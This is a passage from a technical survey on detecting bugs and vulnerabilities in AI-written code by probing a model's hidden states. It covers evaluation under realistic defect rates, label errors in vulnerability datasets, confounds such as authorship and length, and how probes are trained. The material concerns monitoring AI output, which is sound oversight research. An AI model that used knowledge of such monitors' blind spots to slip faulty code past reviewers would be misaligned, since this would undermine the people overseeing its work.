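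A detector's precision on historical data is therefore a poor guide to its precision in use unless the data contain defects at the normal rate. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model that predicts which code changes at Amazon's Prime Video are risky to deploy during live events. On held-out changes from 2024, it reached a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788. If half of those changes were risky, its false positive rate was about 6.3%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would fall to about 40% if only 5% of changes were risky. The company planned to run the model silently during live events next, which would measure its precision at the real base rate.

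### What F1 hides

Many studies summarise a detector with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 does not count true negatives, so a detector gets no credit for leaving sound code unflagged. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate of defects, b. Its F1 is therefore 2b / (1 + b), which is high when most items are defective.

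This matters for a prominent result from Tahimic and Cheng (2025). In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, they looked for features that predict whether Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, will solve a programming problem. They used a benchmark of about 1,000 basic Python problems with three tests each. They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so any feature they found would forecast failure, as Di Cicco's probe does. From all 26 layers, they chose the feature whose strength differed most reliably between problems the model failed and those it solved. It reached an F1 of 0.821, with a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. They concluded that it predicts errors reliably and could serve as an alarm for developers.

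However, Gemma-2-2b solved only 29.9% of the problems. With a failure rate of 70.1%, flagging every answer gives

F1 = 2 × 0.701 / 1.701 ≈ 0.824

which is marginally better than the feature. The difference of 0.003 is too small to mean anything, but the feature clearly adds almost nothing at this cutoff. Out of 1,000 problems with that failure rate, it would flag about 690 of the 701 failures and about 292 of the 299 successes, leaving only 18 answers unflagged. A developer who followed the alarm would review nearly everything. In the version of the model tuned to follow instructions, which failed 61.6% of the problems, the feature's F1 was 0.772 and flagging everything would score 0.762.

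The AUROC of about 0.6 gives a fairer picture. The feature carries some information, but not much.

The base rate also casts doubt on a second conclusion. Tahimic and Cheng found another feature that predicts correct code, with an F1 of only 0.504, and inferred that the model represents errors more clearly than correctness. But only 29.9% of answers were correct, so labelling every answer correct would score 0.460. The correctness feature beats that baseline, while the error feature fails to beat the equivalent baseline of labelling every answer incorrect. Both features have an AUROC of about 0.6, so the difference in F1 is no evidence that the model represents one more clearly than the other.

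The error feature's reported F1 also rose to 0.986 when the model's output was more random. A detector that flags everything would get the same score if the model failed 97% of the problems. Small models fail more often when their output is more random, so the rise probably reflects more failures rather than better detection.

When defects are rare, F1 is also misleading because it can score a probe with many false alarms as highly as one with few. In the 1,000-change example, the probe with 30 correct flags and 95 false alarms has an F1 of 0.34. A probe that finds 10 of the 50 defects and raises one false alarm has an F1 of 0.33. Only the second probe could be used to post review comments under Google's limit, even though its F1 is slightly lower.

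### Missed vulnerabilities at a fixed false positive rate

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu et al., 2024) introduces PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions, and a measure that avoids these problems. The evaluator sets the cutoff so that the detector flags at most 0.5% of sound functions, then reports the share of vulnerable functions the detector misses. The test set contains 695 vulnerable and 25,216 sound functions from the most recent tenth of the data, so the models learn from older code and judge newer code, as they would in use.

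A detector can look good on one measure and poor on another, even on the same data. CodeBERT, a small language model for code, scored an F1 of 62.88% on an older benchmark called BigVul. When its false positive rate was held to 0.5% on the same benchmark, it missed 81.77% of the vulnerabilities.

Results on PrimeVul were worse. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five open models, with between 60 million and 7 billion parameters, on its training data. At the fixed false positive rate, the models missed between 88.8% and 91.5% of the vulnerable functions. Their accuracy was about 97%, close to the 97.3% that a detector would get on this test set by never flagging anything.

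A false positive rate of 0.5% is also too high for review comments. It allows up to 126 false alarms on the 25,216 sound functions, while the best of the five models catches about 78 vulnerable ones, so its precision could be as low as 38%. Precision would probably be even lower on ordinary code, where vulnerable functions are probably rarer. They make up 2.7% of the test set because Ding and colleagues took both vulnerable and sound functions from commits that fixed security flaws.

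PrimeVul also tests models on pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version, which share at least 80% of their text. A model passes only if it labels both correctly. StarCoder2, one of the 7-billion-parameter models, passed on 2.3% of the 564 pairs and labeled both versions not vulnerable in 88.3%. GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on this test, even when it reasoned step by step. All these models are several generations old, so the figures do not show what a current model can do, but the measures apply to any detector.

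Wiryadi used an easier version of the paired test, in which a probe only had to rank the vulnerable function above its fixed version. A probe gains little on this measure, called paired ranking accuracy, by detecting a function's topic or size, because the two versions do nearly the same thing and are similar in length. But paired ranking accuracy cannot be converted into precision. Suppose a probe scores one pair at 0.31 and 0.30 and another at 0.81 and 0.80, with the vulnerable version higher each time. It ranks both pairs correctly, yet any cutoff that catches both vulnerable functions also flags the sound one at 0.80.

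A detector should also beat simple alternatives on the same data. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) compared language models with a classifier that used only code metrics, simple measurements of a function's size and structure. The best fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 20.69% and the classifier 20.32%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random guessing scored about 4%. A probe that does no better than such a classifier may be measuring little more than size and complexity.

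### Defects found for a given amount of reading

Researchers in defect prediction faced the same measurement questions long before language models. A defect predictor estimates which files or changes are likely to contain bugs, using data such as the size of the code, how often it has changed and how many bugs it has had. The aim is to direct testing and review to the code that needs them most.

Researchers in the field learned to account for the effort of reading flagged code. Suppose one predictor flags a 2,000-line file with four defects, and another flags ten 100-line files with one defect each. Every flagged file is defective, but reviewers find two defects per 1,000 lines with the first predictor and ten with the second. Measures that account for this difference are called effort-aware. A common one is the share of all defects that reviewers find by reading the top-ranked 20% of the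 code. These measures suit probes well because a probe may partly detect the length of the code.

Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, applied this measure and two others to 26 published methods for predicting defects in one project from data on others. One of the others is the expected cost of mistakes:

cost = (FP + C × FN) / all items

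C is the cost of a missed defect divided by the cost of one unnecessary check. Earlier research put C between 15 and 50, and Herbold used 15. On average, treating all code as defective did better than the 26 methods. Only one method did significantly better than this baseline, and only on one of the three measures in one of the two datasets. The ranking of methods by cost did not correlate with an earlier ranking by AUROC, F1 and similar measures.

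Defects affected 34% and 17% of the Java classes in these datasets, so checking everything wastes less effort than it would at 5%. In the 1,000-change example with C at 15, the probe that flags 125 changes has a loss of 0.395 per change, compared with 0.95 for checking everything and 0.75 for checking nothing. Checking everything is better than using the probe only if a missed defect is worse than about 43 unnecessary checks.

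The cautious probe, with 10 defects found and one false alarm, has a cost of 0.601 by the same formula. The noisy probe therefore scores much better, even though three quarters of its flags are wrong. The formula assumes that reviewers examine the ninety-fifth false alarm as carefully as the first, but the experience of Coverity and Google suggests that developers would have stopped reading long before then. The formula is more useful when people have committed to reading a fixed amount of code and only need to know where to start.

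Meta judges its predictor in this way. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe a score for the risk that a code change will cause a severe incident. During sensitive periods such as Black Friday, the company holds back the riskiest changes. If it held back a random 10%, it would prevent about 10% of the incidents that changes cause, so the model has to do better than that. The researchers tested several models on past changes, including some that read the code:

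| Model | Incidents caught by holding back 5% of changes | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Regression on facts about the change, its author and its files | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| Classifier on internal vectors of a 13-billion-parameter language model | 12% | 23% | 76% |
| The same language model, fine-tuned to predict risk | 26% | 42% | 89% |

The third row is close to a probe. Abreu and colleagues took a model trained on code and on Meta's past changes and, without altering it, trained a small classifier on its internal vectors. The classifier did much better than chance but worse than a regression that doesn't use the content of the code. Fine-tuning the whole model made it do better than the regression. Part of the regression's advantage over the classifier may come from the task, since whether a change causes an incident depends on which service it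 affects as well as on whether the code is right.

A weak probe is more useful for ordering a review queue than for writing comments. Under the same assumption of normal scores, and with 5% of changes defective, a probe with an AUROC of 0.65 cannot be used to post any review comments at 90% precision. But reviewers who read the 10% of changes it ranks highest would see about 22% of the defects, roughly twice as many as if they chose changes at random. With an AUROC of 0.90, they would see about 64%.

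### Predictors in unfamiliar projects

Defect predictors often work on the project that supplied their training data and fail on others. *Cross-project defect prediction* describes an experiment that Zimmermann and four colleagues published in 2009. They used 12 systems, including Firefox, Eclipse and parts of Windows, and tested 622 combinations in which a model trained on one project predicted defects in another. Only 21 combinations (3.4%) met their criterion for success, which was precision, recall and accuracy all above 0.75.

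Prediction could fail even between similar projects. Firefox and Internet Explorer are both web browsers of comparable size. A model trained on Firefox predicted defects in Internet Explorer with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88, but a model trained on Internet Explorer predicted defects in Firefox with a precision of 0.54 and a recall of only 0.04. Later methods did better, but when Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski replicated 24 of them in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, the methods still seldom reached 0.75 on all three measures.

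Probes may transfer better, because a hidden state reflects the content of the code, while the older predictors relied on counts whose meaning differs between projects, but this needs testing. A probe's cutoff is particularly likely to transfer badly. If sound code scores slightly higher in a new project than in the old one, the probe may still rank code equally well while its false positive rate rises from 0.35% to several percent. A team should therefore measure the false positive rate on its own code before it shows anyone a warning, and test sets should come from projects left entirely out of the training data.

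### Accurate predictions that changed nothing

Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) deployed a defect predictor across Google to test whether it helped developers, and found no identifiable change in the developers' behavior (*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*).

Peters (2013) explains, in a review with the same title, how Lewis and colleagues chose the algorithm. They first showed volunteer developers the results of existing methods, including one that simply ranks files by the number of bugs fixed in them, and drew three requirements from the developers' responses. The output should suggest an action, the reason for a flag should be obvious, and the predictor should favour files that are causing problems now over files that caused them years ago. They then built a version that met the second and third requirements, but it did not suggest what developers should do about a flagged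 file, and they blamed the failure on this.

Boyter (2015) quotes one of the study's researchers, who pointed out that developers had judged the underlying method fairly good at finding bad code. The researcher thought the predictions might be more useful to other software, for example to decide which tests to run first.

A more recent trial at Meta had a better result. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment on more than 15,000 changes, all from the 5% that the company's risk model scored highest. For the treatment group, the system assigned an additional reviewer who knew the code. An author who tried to merge without that reviewer's approval, or without resolving the warning another way, was prompted for a reason but could still proceed. Reviewers left more comments and authors made more revisions.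 The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56% in relative terms, while processing time rose by only 0.45%.

The main difference from Google's trial is that Meta's score triggered a specific action. The system highlighted risky parts of the code, named a person to ask and showed authors how to clear the warning. A probe's score could trigger the same process even without an explanation of the score.

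But Paraspatki and colleagues measured only comments, revisions and the model's own risk score, not whether fewer defects reached users. A programmer could lower the risk score without making the code safer. The experiment shows that a score can change how people review code. Finding out whether the extra review prevents enough defects to justify the time would require a trial that follows the changes after they merge and counts incidents in both groups.

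## Collecting code with reliable defect labels

A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled defective from those labelled sound. If many labels are wrong, it learns the wrong distinction, and a test set with the same errors will hide the problem. Labelled code comes mainly from three sources: a model's own programs, judged by tests; functions from before and after a real security fix; and working programs into which researchers have inserted a bug.

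### The model's own attempts, judged by tests

For functional bugs, the simplest method is to have a model attempt many programming problems and run each attempt against the problem's tests. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) did this with four open models on two benchmarks. The method takes little effort, and the faulty programs contain the models' own mistakes.

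A failed test is usually good evidence of a bug, but passing every test is weaker evidence of correctness, because the tests may not include the input that triggers the bug. Label errors are therefore mostly among the examples labeled "correct". When a probe correctly flags one of these mislabeled programs, the evaluation counts it as a false alarm. Functional tests also miss most vulnerabilities, so a probe for insecure code needs labels from another source.

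Klassert also generated repaired versions of the incorrect programs for one benchmark and two of the models. The lines that differ between a program and its repaired version serve as labels for the bug's location.

### Functions from security fixes

Most vulnerability datasets start from commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a codebase. Researchers collect commits that fixed a disclosed vulnerability. For every function a commit changed, they label the old version as vulnerable and the new version as sound. They also label unchanged functions as sound.

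When a commit fixes a vulnerability but also changes other functions, labeling every changed function as vulnerable produces false labels. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) traces one such case in the compression library zstd. The commit changed four functions, and BigVul, a widely used dataset, labels all four vulnerable. Only one had the defect, which could write one byte past the end of the output buffer. In the other three, the commit only added logging calls.

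In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) checked 70 functions labelled vulnerable in each of four datasets. The labels were right for 54% of the functions in BigVul and 80% in Devign, both of which draw on commits. In D2A, which relies on static analyser warnings that disappear after a fix, 29% were right. In Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs, all the checked labels were right.

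Later audits of similar data gave quite different numbers. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked 100 functions per dataset. Ding and colleagues checked 50, but took their BigVul and DiverseVul figures from an earlier audit. The table shows the share of "vulnerable" labels that each audit confirmed.

| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Zhang and Chen |
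|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% | 40% (43% rejected) |
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 24% | not audited |
| DiverseVul | not audited | 65% | 60% | 56% (11% rejected) |
| PrimeVul | not audited | not audited | 86–92% | 92% (1% rejected) |

Estimates of Devign's label accuracy range from 24% to 80%, largely because the auditors used different rules. Croft and colleagues accepted ambiguous cases, such as a function that calls a vulnerable one. Risse and colleagues accepted only the function that was the source of the flaw. Ding and colleagues also rejected functions when the flaw was spread across several. A figure for label accuracy therefore means little unless the auditors state what they counted as vulnerable.

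Risse and colleagues also recorded why labels were wrong. In Devign, 54% of the wrong labels came from commits that fixed no vulnerability, because the dataset's creators searched commit messages for security-related words. In DiverseVul, 66% came from changes that the fix made necessary elsewhere. For example, if a repaired function needs a new argument for a buffer's size, the programmer has to edit every function that calls it.

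Zhang and Chen tested labels by running the code. For each of 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable, an agent built on Claude Opus 5.0 tried to rebuild the old program, trigger the flaw and repeat the attempt on the fixed version. It confirmed a defect in 57% and rejected the label in 19%. Most of the rest remained undecided, since failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that the code is sound. Zhang and Chen reviewed 581 of the decisions without seeing the agent's verdicts and agreed with at least 90% in every group. The audit cost about $60,000 and took about 20 minutes of agent time per function. A confirmed function contains some real defect, but it may not be the one in the vulnerability report, and an attacker may not be able to reach it.

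### What wrong labels and duplicates do to a detector

Croft and colleagues trained a detector on BigVul and ran it on their hand-checked sample, which contained only functions labelled vulnerable. Wrongly labelled functions made up 46% of the sample and half of the functions the detector flagged. So the detector had apparently learned to recognise functions that a security commit had changed, and could not tell which of them were vulnerable.

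Such errors can leave the AUROC almost unchanged. When Zhang and Chen rescored one BigVul detector against their corrected labels, its precision fell from 91% to 47%, while its AUROC went from 0.965 to 0.960. The relabelled functions are few compared with the sound ones, so they hardly affect the AUROC, but they make up much of what the detector flags. The corrected test set also leaves out undecided functions, so relabelling may not explain all of the drop in precision.

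Duplicates cause a different problem, because a detector can score well by recognising test items it saw during training. About 98% of the functions in D2A had a near copy with the same label. When Croft and colleagues removed the copies shared between training and test data, the detector's recall on D2A fell from 63% to 5%. Removing them made no significant difference on BigVul, where 17% of functions had near copies.

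Copies of the same function can also have opposite labels. Zhang and Chen compared BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul after removing comments and differences in spacing. About 10% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appeared with a "sound" label, usually in one of the other two datasets. A team that merges datasets without checking for these conflicts will train its probe on contradictory examples.

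### What later datasets changed

Ding and colleagues labeled a function in their PrimeVul dataset as vulnerable if it was the only function that the security commit changed. They also used the label if the official description of the vulnerability named the function, or named a file in which the commit changed only that function. They ignored spacing when they searched for duplicates, and kept functions from the same commit together when they split the data by date.

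These rules greatly improved the labels, and the audit by execution is consistent with the accuracy reported in the PrimeVul paper. But the rules favour simple fixes with clear descriptions. Flaws that arise from the interaction of several functions are less likely to qualify, so a probe trained on PrimeVul will learn from few examples of them.

Other datasets have different trade-offs. SVEN has hand-checked labels, 94% of which Ding and colleagues upheld, but it contains only about 1,600 functions and nine types of weakness. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (the 2025 review) describes CleanVul, whose creators used a language model to filter out refactorings and test updates. The model scored each change from 0 to 4 for how likely it was to fix a vulnerability. CleanVul covers five groups of languages, including Python and JavaScript,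 whereas most commonly used datasets contain only C and C++.

Even a correctly labeled function may lack the context needed to tell whether it is vulnerable. Of the 300 functions that Risse and colleagues checked, 151 were truly vulnerable, but none of these could be identified from its own code alone. One function divides by an argument called num_splits, so it crashes if the argument is zero, but that can happen only if its callers don't check the value first. A simple classifier given only word counts still scored close to leading detectors on these datasets, which suggests that high scores can come from vocabulary. Some newer datasets include context. *VulInstruct* (2025) uses CORRECT, a set of 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, supplied with the functions they call, type declarations and global variables.

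### Difficulty, length, style and authorship

Even with perfect labels, defective and sound examples may differ in ways unrelated to the defect. These differences are called confounds.

Task difficulty is the most obvious confound in a model's own attempts, and it may explain part of the success of Di Cicco's forecasts. Comparing passing and failing attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty. This requires several attempts at each problem, and problems that the model always solves or always fails cannot contribute.

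Differences in authorship and style are harder to notice. Many studies pair a benchmark's reference solution with a model's failing attempt. In the odd-numbers example, the reference solution is a single expression, while the model's attempt uses a loop and a running total. A direction computed from many such pairs may partly separate reference solutions from model-written code. That distinction would be useless to an overseer, because the model writes all the code under review. The correct examples should therefore come from the same model as the faulty ones.

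In pairs from security fixes, the sound version is always the later one, so a probe may also learn what recently edited code looks like. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, point out that ruling this out would require before-and-after pairs from ordinary refactoring. The only such collection they found, for C++, has 16 examples.

Length differs too. In one of their datasets of C code, the vulnerable versions were 20% longer on average. To remove the linear effect of length, a researcher fits a regression that predicts the hidden state h from the number of characters n, and trains the probe on what remains:

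h′ = h − (a + b log n)

Here a and b are vectors estimated from the training data. The regression should cover both classes together, because fitting it to each class separately would subtract the average difference between them, which the probe needs. Melo and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed after they controlled for length. But the correction removes only a linear effect, so a more flexible probe could still recover length from the remainder.

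The type of code is also easy to read from hidden states. Melo and colleagues' probes distinguished types of weakness from each other with a median AUROC of 0.877, much better than they distinguished vulnerable code from fixed code. If the vulnerable examples mostly handle memory and the sound ones mostly format text, a probe can succeed without detecting any vulnerability. Each type of weakness therefore needs sound examples that perform the same kind of task.

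### How to split the data

Researchers usually test a probe by cross-validation. They divide the data into parts called folds, train the probe on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold.

Both members of a pair should be in the same fold. Otherwise the probe may be trained on a vulnerable function and tested on its nearly identical fix. This does not necessarily inflate the score, because the two have opposite labels and a probe that has memorised one may mislabel the other. Melo and colleagues found that the choice of split shifted AUROC by 0.055 when they read the last token and by 0.016 when they averaged over all tokens. A shift of 0.055 could easily change which of two probes appears better.

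As with defect predictors, the test should also use projects that are not in the probe's training data. This matters most when a few projects dominate the data, as in Zhang and Chen's merged dataset, where Linux and Chrome supply 37% of the functions. For generated code, all attempts at a task should go in the same fold. Holding out a whole CWE type also tests whether the probe responds to types of vulnerability that were not in its training data.

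### Pairs that differ only in an inserted bug

In principle, inserting bugs on purpose avoids most of these problems. The researcher knows exactly what is wrong, and the correct and buggy versions share an author, a task and nearly all their text. Ribeiro and colleagues expected such pairs to give a cleaner correctness direction than a model's failing attempts, and they built a large set of them to test this.

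The researchers started from the reference solutions of two Python benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that call external libraries. A program applied 20 mutation operators, each making one small edit, such as changing == to !=, replacing 5 with 6, deleting a statement or returning None. It checked types first to avoid edits such as turning the addition of two strings into a subtraction, which would crash at once. The researchers ran every altered program, or mutant, and kept those that failed the tests, leaving 27,928 mutants for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

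Next, they had a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, refactor the mutants without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables. They kept a refactored version only if it failed in the same way as the original mutant. The resulting 9,585 and 1,262 programs looked different from the mutants but had the same faults.

The researchers then computed directions from the difference in average hidden states, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each direction on held-out pairs of the same kind. They also used it to pick the correct program from four candidates, including failed attempts that a model had written independently. Guessing would pick correctly 25% of the time.

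| Benchmark and training pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Correct program picked from four |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, real failing attempts | not tested | 56.7% |
| BigCodeBench, mutants | 83.3% | 19.6% |
| BigCodeBench, mutants and refactored mutants | 81.7% | 19.0% |
| HumanEval, real failing attempts | not tested | 52.8% |
| HumanEval, mutants | 71.6% | 47.6% |
| HumanEval, mutants and refactored mutants | 71.1% | 48.5% |

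On BigCodeBench, the direction from the mutants separated new mutants well but did worse than guessing on the real attempts. Even a direction from another benchmark, MBPP+, did better, at 35.2%. On HumanEval the loss was only about five points.

Part of the failure came from using the layer that best separated mutants, which was not the one that best ranked real attempts. Choosing the layer on held-out benchmark tasks instead raised the result from 19.6% to 32.9%. Even with the best possible layer for each, the mutant direction reached 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the direction from real attempts. Training on every mutant instead of one per task improved the separation of mutants to 85.9% but left the ranking result at 19.1%.

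Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different problem from judging an independent attempt, which may use another algorithm. They also acknowledge that their operators check types but don't check whether a programmer or a model would plausibly make the mistake.

Authorship may also explain some of the gap. The direction from real attempts came from pairs of reference solutions and model-written code, so some of its 56.7% may reflect differences in style that using mutants had removed. Adding the refactored mutants, which a model had rewritten, did not help. This is only weak evidence against a style shortcut, because refactoring a reference solution does not make it look like an independent attempt.

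Inserted bugs are therefore a poor substitute for real mistakes as the main training data, but they are useful for testing whether a probe reacts to a known fault and whether it can find the faulty line. Juliet has the same trade-off for vulnerabilities, because its labels are reliable but 84% of its functions have near copies.

A more promising way to build controlled pairs is to take a program that the model got wrong and repair it with as few edits as possible. The two versions would then differ mainly in a mistake that the model actually made. Klassert's repaired programs come close to this approach. Someone would still have to check that the probe had not learned to recognise repaired code.

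### A checklist for a usable dataset

- Collect most of the code from the model that needs oversight, doing the kind of work it will do in practice, in the same languages and with the same libraries. If a separate reviewer model will read the code, record the reviewer's hidden states on this same code.
- For each task, include both sound and defective attempts by that model. For vulnerabilities, include sound code that does the same kind of work as the vulnerable code.
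- Write down what counts as defective and how much surrounding code one needs to decide. Give the probe that context too.
- Confirm defects by running the code where possible, and leave undecided cases out instead of labelling them sound.
- Have people check a random sample from each class. If they uphold 90 of 100 labels, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.
- Remove duplicates after stripping comments and spacing, and resolve any copies with conflicting labels.
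- Keep pairs, commits and attempts at the same task together when splitting the data. Hold out whole projects and some CWE types, and test on newer code than the probe trained on.
- Record each item's length, task, author, project and CWE type, and report how well a classifier does with these facts alone.
- Use inserted bugs as a supplement, and choose the layer and the cutoff on real attempts.
- Set aside a sample of ordinary changes with defects at their natural rate, for measuring precision.

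## Training a probe to detect functional bugs

Once a team has labelled programs, training a probe is quick. Ribeiro and Devanbu needed less than four seconds on average to fit a direction and choose a layer. Deciding which hidden states to read and how to turn them into a score is harder, because these decisions can shift accuracy by 20 points or more. A probe can also score well by detecting something other than bugs, such as a hard problem or an unfamiliar coding style.

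### Recording the hidden states

The researcher gives the model a task together with a program and records hidden states as the model processes the text. There are three natural places to read:

- At the end of the prompt, before the model has written any code. A probe that reads here can only make a forecast.
- While the model is writing. A warning at this stage could stop a faulty program early, but the program is still incomplete.
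- At the last token of the code, whose hidden state can draw on everything before it.

The researcher can average the hidden states of all the tokens in the answer instead of using only the last token's. The average keeps more information about the middle of the program, but it also includes many tokens unrelated to the fault.

Nobody knows in advance which layer will work best. Middle and late layers usually do better than early ones, and neighbouring layers often do about equally well. Di Cicco compared the last eight of a Qwen model's 36 layers in cross-validation, and the AUROC ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878.

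Software for fast text generation often gives no access to hidden states. Klassert therefore saved each answer and ran it through the same model again in different software. The two programs produced slightly different token probabilities, so a team should record hidden states for training the same way it will when it uses the probe.

### Three ways to compute a score

The simplest method is the mean difference described earlier. With ā₊ and ā₋ for the average hidden states of the correct and faulty programs, the direction is

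v = ā₊ − ā₋

A new program's score is its position along v, as before.

The principal component method works on pairs. For each task i, the researcher subtracts the faulty program's hidden state from the correct one's to get a difference dᵢ, then subtracts the average difference d̄ from each. The direction is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

Σ ((dᵢ − d̄) · v)²

It is the axis along which the differences vary most. Its sign is arbitrary, so the researcher picks the sign that gives most of the correct programs the higher score.

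Logistic regression is the weighted sum described earlier, converted into a probability that the program is correct:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for correct programs and 0 for faulty ones. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with more weights than training examples can fit its training labels perfectly and learn nothing useful. Di Cicco had 2,560 numbers per hidden state and only 444 programs, so the experiment first compressed the hidden states and then tried five penalty strengths. The combination of layer and penalty that won most often used the strongest penalty.

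A small example shows how the first two methods can disagree. Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers and that there are three training pairs:

| Task | Correct program | Faulty program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, −2) |
| 2 | (4, 5) | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (0, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Average | (3, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |

The mean difference is v = (2, 1), which has length √5 ≈ 2.24. Now take two new programs, A with the hidden state (3, 2) and B with (1, 4). Their scores are

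A: (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 2.24 ≈ 3.58

B: (1 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 2.24 ≈ 2.68

Correct programs score 4.02 on average, and faulty ones score 1.79. With a cutoff halfway between these averages, at 2.91, the probe accepts A and flags B.

To find the principal component, the researcher first centres the differences by subtracting their average, which leaves (0, −3), (0, 3) and (0, 0). All the remaining variation is in the second number, so the direction is (0, 1). This direction scores A at 2 and B at 4, which reverses the ranking. The first number was 2 higher for the correct program in every training pair, but centring removed this shared shift. If the researcher randomly chooses which program to subtract from the other in each pair, centring removes much less of the shift, but the method still picks the direction with the most variation.

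Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two methods in a study of 576 combinations of settings. The mean difference generally did better on both benchmarks. The choice of method was the only setting for which the same option did better on both.

### Choosing settings on validation data

The researcher needs three separate sets of tasks to choose the remaining settings fairly. They train the probe on the first set and use the second, the validation set, to choose the layer, the token position and the penalty. The third, the test set, gives the reported result, and the researcher should use it only once. Trying every layer on the test set and reporting the best one inflates the result. In Ribeiro and Devanbu's experiment with OpenCoder on HumanEval, the layer chosen on the validation set gave an accuracy of 44.0%, while the layer that scored highest on the test set gave 56.5%.

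With few tasks, a single split can give a misleadingly high or low score. Di Cicco therefore repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits, each time choosing the layer and penalty using only the training part. The most frequently chosen layer was selected in only 16 of the 50 splits.

The best token position for a probe can depend on the kind of task. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a mean-difference direction with four candidates, where guessing gives 25%. On BigCodeBench's library tasks, it reached 71–77% when they averaged over the answer's tokens and 48–54% at the last token. On HumanEval's short algorithm problems, the last token did better, with 65–75% against 50–64% for averaging.

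The wording around the code also affects how well a probe works. One set of directions came from prompts that told the model to "consider the amount of correctness" in the code. On BigCodeBench, these directions scored 63–69% at the last token when the test prompts had the same wording and 37–55% when the test prompts contained only the task and the code. A team should therefore use the same prompt when training and applying the probe, and choose the token position on its own validation data. AutoProbe, by some of the researchers behind the OPENIA probe discussed below, automates part of this by learning which hidden states to read for each model.

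### Picking the correct program

Ribeiro and Devanbu's original experiment is the main evidence that a model's hidden states contain more information about correctness than its answers do. They compared their direction with the average log-probability that the model assigned to each program's tokens, and with the confidence that the model stated when asked, either on a seven-level scale or as true or false. The direction did better than both for all four models on both benchmarks. With the best source of training pairs for each model, it picked the correct program in 41% to 63% of tasks.

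However, the correct candidate was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the three faulty ones always came from language models. On BigCodeBench, selecting by token probability found the correct program in only 5–6% of tasks, far below the 25% expected from guessing. This happened because the models assigned much higher probability to the model-written programs than to the reference solution. A detector that selected code unlike a model's would therefore probably have done well.

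A second experiment removed this clue. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the direction ranked them. The table shows the BigCodeBench results as percentages. A single model wrote the synthetic pairs, with one correct and one faulty program for each of 20 invented tasks.

| Test | Method | Mistral | Qwen | CodeLlama | OpenCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution picked from four | Token probability | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
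| | Best form of stated confidence | 28.9 | 41.1 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| | Direction from BigCodeBench pairs | 51.1 | 54.4 | 50.3 | 56.3 |
| | Direction from synthetic pairs | 33.0 | 12.2 | 22.2 | 30.5 |
| Correct program ranked first of the model's own ten | Random choice | 3.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| | Direction from BigCodeBench pairs | 1.4 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| | Direction from synthetic pairs | 5.7 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 8.4 |

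The direction from BigCodeBench pairs did far better than the direction from synthetic pairs when the correct program had a different author, but it did worse than random choice when all the programs came from the same model. The synthetic pairs contain no difference in authorship, and the direction from them did better on the models' own attempts. These results would be expected if the BigCodeBench direction partly measured authorship. The evidence is not conclusive, because the models solved so few of these tasks that a difference of four percentage points is only about 15 tasks.

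Even the better direction had little practical value here. When OpenCoder wrote a single program per task at a less random setting, it solved 11.4% of the tasks. No method of choosing from ten more varied attempts solved as many.

On HumanEval, results for the models' own attempts were mixed. For Qwen, the direction ranked a correct program first in 85.1% of tasks, compared with 64.5% for random choice and 80.2% for ranking by token probability. It did no better than random choice for CodeLlama, and worse than random choice for OpenCoder (63.6% against 76.9%). The later study by Ribeiro and colleagues used better settings and reached a higher accuracy of 71–77%, but this may also include an authorship effect because the study used the same kind of candidates as the original test.

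### Judging finished programs one at a time

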